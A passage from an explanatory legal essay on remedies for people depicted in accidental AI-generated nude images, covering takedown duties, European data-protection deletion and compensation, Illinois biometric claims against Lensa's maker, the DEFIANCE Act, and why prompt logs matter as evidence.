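The best reply is that wrongly removing a picture usually does less harm than wrongly leaving one up. Having a lawful holiday picture taken down for a week is annoying, but someone can lose her job over a nude that stays up that long. The platform also can't tell from the picture whether the person in it consented, so it has to rely on her word. Pfefferkorn herself thinks the removal duty could do a lot of good, because many victims dread that anyone who looks them up will find the pictures.

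That reply justifies removing pictures quickly, but not refusing to restore lawful ones. Copyright law lets the person who posted something object to its removal, and makes people who knowingly lie in a complaint liable for damages. Congress could add similar rules here, but it should require evidence that the person depicted consented before a platform restores a nude. Otherwise, an abuser could get it restored by filling in a form.

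Accidental nudes are the easiest cases for such a system. The man who wanted a birthday card has no reason to defend the picture and would probably delete it once he heard about the complaint. Platforms should therefore ask whoever posted a picture if they object to its removal, but remove it without waiting for an answer.

### When nobody posted the picture

None of the removal duties helps a customer who finds a nude of herself in a batch of portraits that nobody else has seen. She may still want the company to delete the image, her selfies and any data derived from her face.

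European and British data protection law gives her a right to have her data deleted in many cases, for instance when the company no longer needs it or has used it unlawfully. The right belongs to the person the data describes, so the woman on the birthday card has it too, even though her friend uploaded the photograph. The friend is probably exempt from data protection law because he was using the app privately, but that exemption doesn't cover the provider.

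Deleting her photographs may not be enough. If the company trained a small add-on to its model on her selfies, the add-on can still generate her face without them. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, did not regard a model trained to mimic one person's voice as anonymous, and the add-on is similar. A provider should therefore delete the add-on as well.

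American regulators have demanded something similar. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage app that it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photographs it had promised to delete. Everalbum had to delete the photographs, the numerical descriptions of users' faces and the models it had built with them. The FTC could order this because the company had allegedly deceived its users. If an app hasn't deceived anyone, its American customers may have no general right to deletion, depending on their state.

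European law can also provide compensation. The EU's top court decided in 2023 that people can claim for distress caused by a breach of data protection law, however minor the distress, and that fear of misuse can count as damage. This is better for her than the new product liability rules, which require a medically recognised condition. She must prove that she suffered damage and that the company broke the law, but not that anyone wanted the nude. The nude alone may not prove a breach, though she could argue that the company had no legal basis for making a sexual image from her face. If she proves a breach, the company can avoid liability only by proving that it was not responsible for the damage.

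### Face data and the case against Lensa's maker

Illinois has an unusually strong biometric data law, which requires companies to get written permission before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently, or $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose, without having to prove any further injury.

In February 2023, several Illinois residents sued Prisma Labs, Lensa's maker, under this law in a federal court in California, alleging that the app had collected their face geometry without proper permission. Prisma argued that its terms of service required customers to settle disputes in private arbitration. In August 2023, Judge Charles Breyer agreed and sent the case to arbitration without deciding whether Lensa had broken Illinois law.

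If someone uploads a friend's photograph, the app's maker would find it harder to force the friend into arbitration, because she never accepted the terms. Her claim would still depend on what the app calculated from her face. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Illinois's biometric privacy law does not cover numbers derived from a face if they can't identify anyone. Many face-insertion generators use numbers from face recognition software, which is designed to identify people, so their makers may be easier to sue.

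A customer can bring a claim under this law even if nobody intended to make a nude image, but the law doesn't compensate them for the image itself. A customer who received a flattering portrait would have the same claim as one who was shown topless. The law may encourage companies to ask permission before they scan a face, but it gives them no reason to fix a model that generates nude images of people.

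### Suing over the picture itself

American law on sexual images depends much more on whether someone is at fault. Since 2022 people have been able to sue in federal court over intimate images shared without their consent, but only if whoever shared the image knew they hadn't consented or recklessly ignored that possibility. That excludes a customer whose picture nobody shared. The DEFIANCE Act would cover her, but only if someone had acted knowingly. The House doesn't appear to have voted on the bill, and if it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

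A lawsuit from June 2026 shows why a log of prompts can matter. A lifestyle influencer had agreed to be a brand ambassador for EBY, an underwear company. She alleges that it used AI to make a deepfake of her and posted a video in which she appeared partly nude, according to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*. If the allegation is true, the company is responsible for posting the video either way, but how badly it behaved depends partly on whether somebody asked for the nudity or a tool added it to an ordinary underwear advertisement. The company's prompts should show which happened.

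The table shows which remedies would help after an accident.

| Remedy | Does it need a culprit? | Does it help if nobody posted the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| US 48-hour removal | No | No |
| British removal duty | Often, because the post must amount to an offence | No |
| Australian removal order | No | No |
| StopNCII | No | Yes, if she has the file |
| Deletion under European data protection law | No | Yes |
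| Compensation under European data protection law | No, but the company must have broken the law | Yes |
| Illinois biometric claim | No, but the company must have been at least negligent | Yes, though not for the nude itself |
| DEFIANCE Act (not yet law) | Yes | Yes, if someone knowingly made it |

The order in which she uses these remedies matters, because having the company erase everything may destroy the evidence of what her friend typed and whether the company's own prompt caused the nude. In Europe, she can first ask for a copy of her data, although the company may withhold parts that concern her friend. She can also require the company to keep the data she needs for a legal claim and not use it for anything else.

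A better-designed log would make this choice easier. A provider needs to keep only the text, the chosen style, the model version and the hashes of the two pictures to show what the user asked for. It could delete the selfie and the nude within days and still confirm a year later that the man had asked for balloons.
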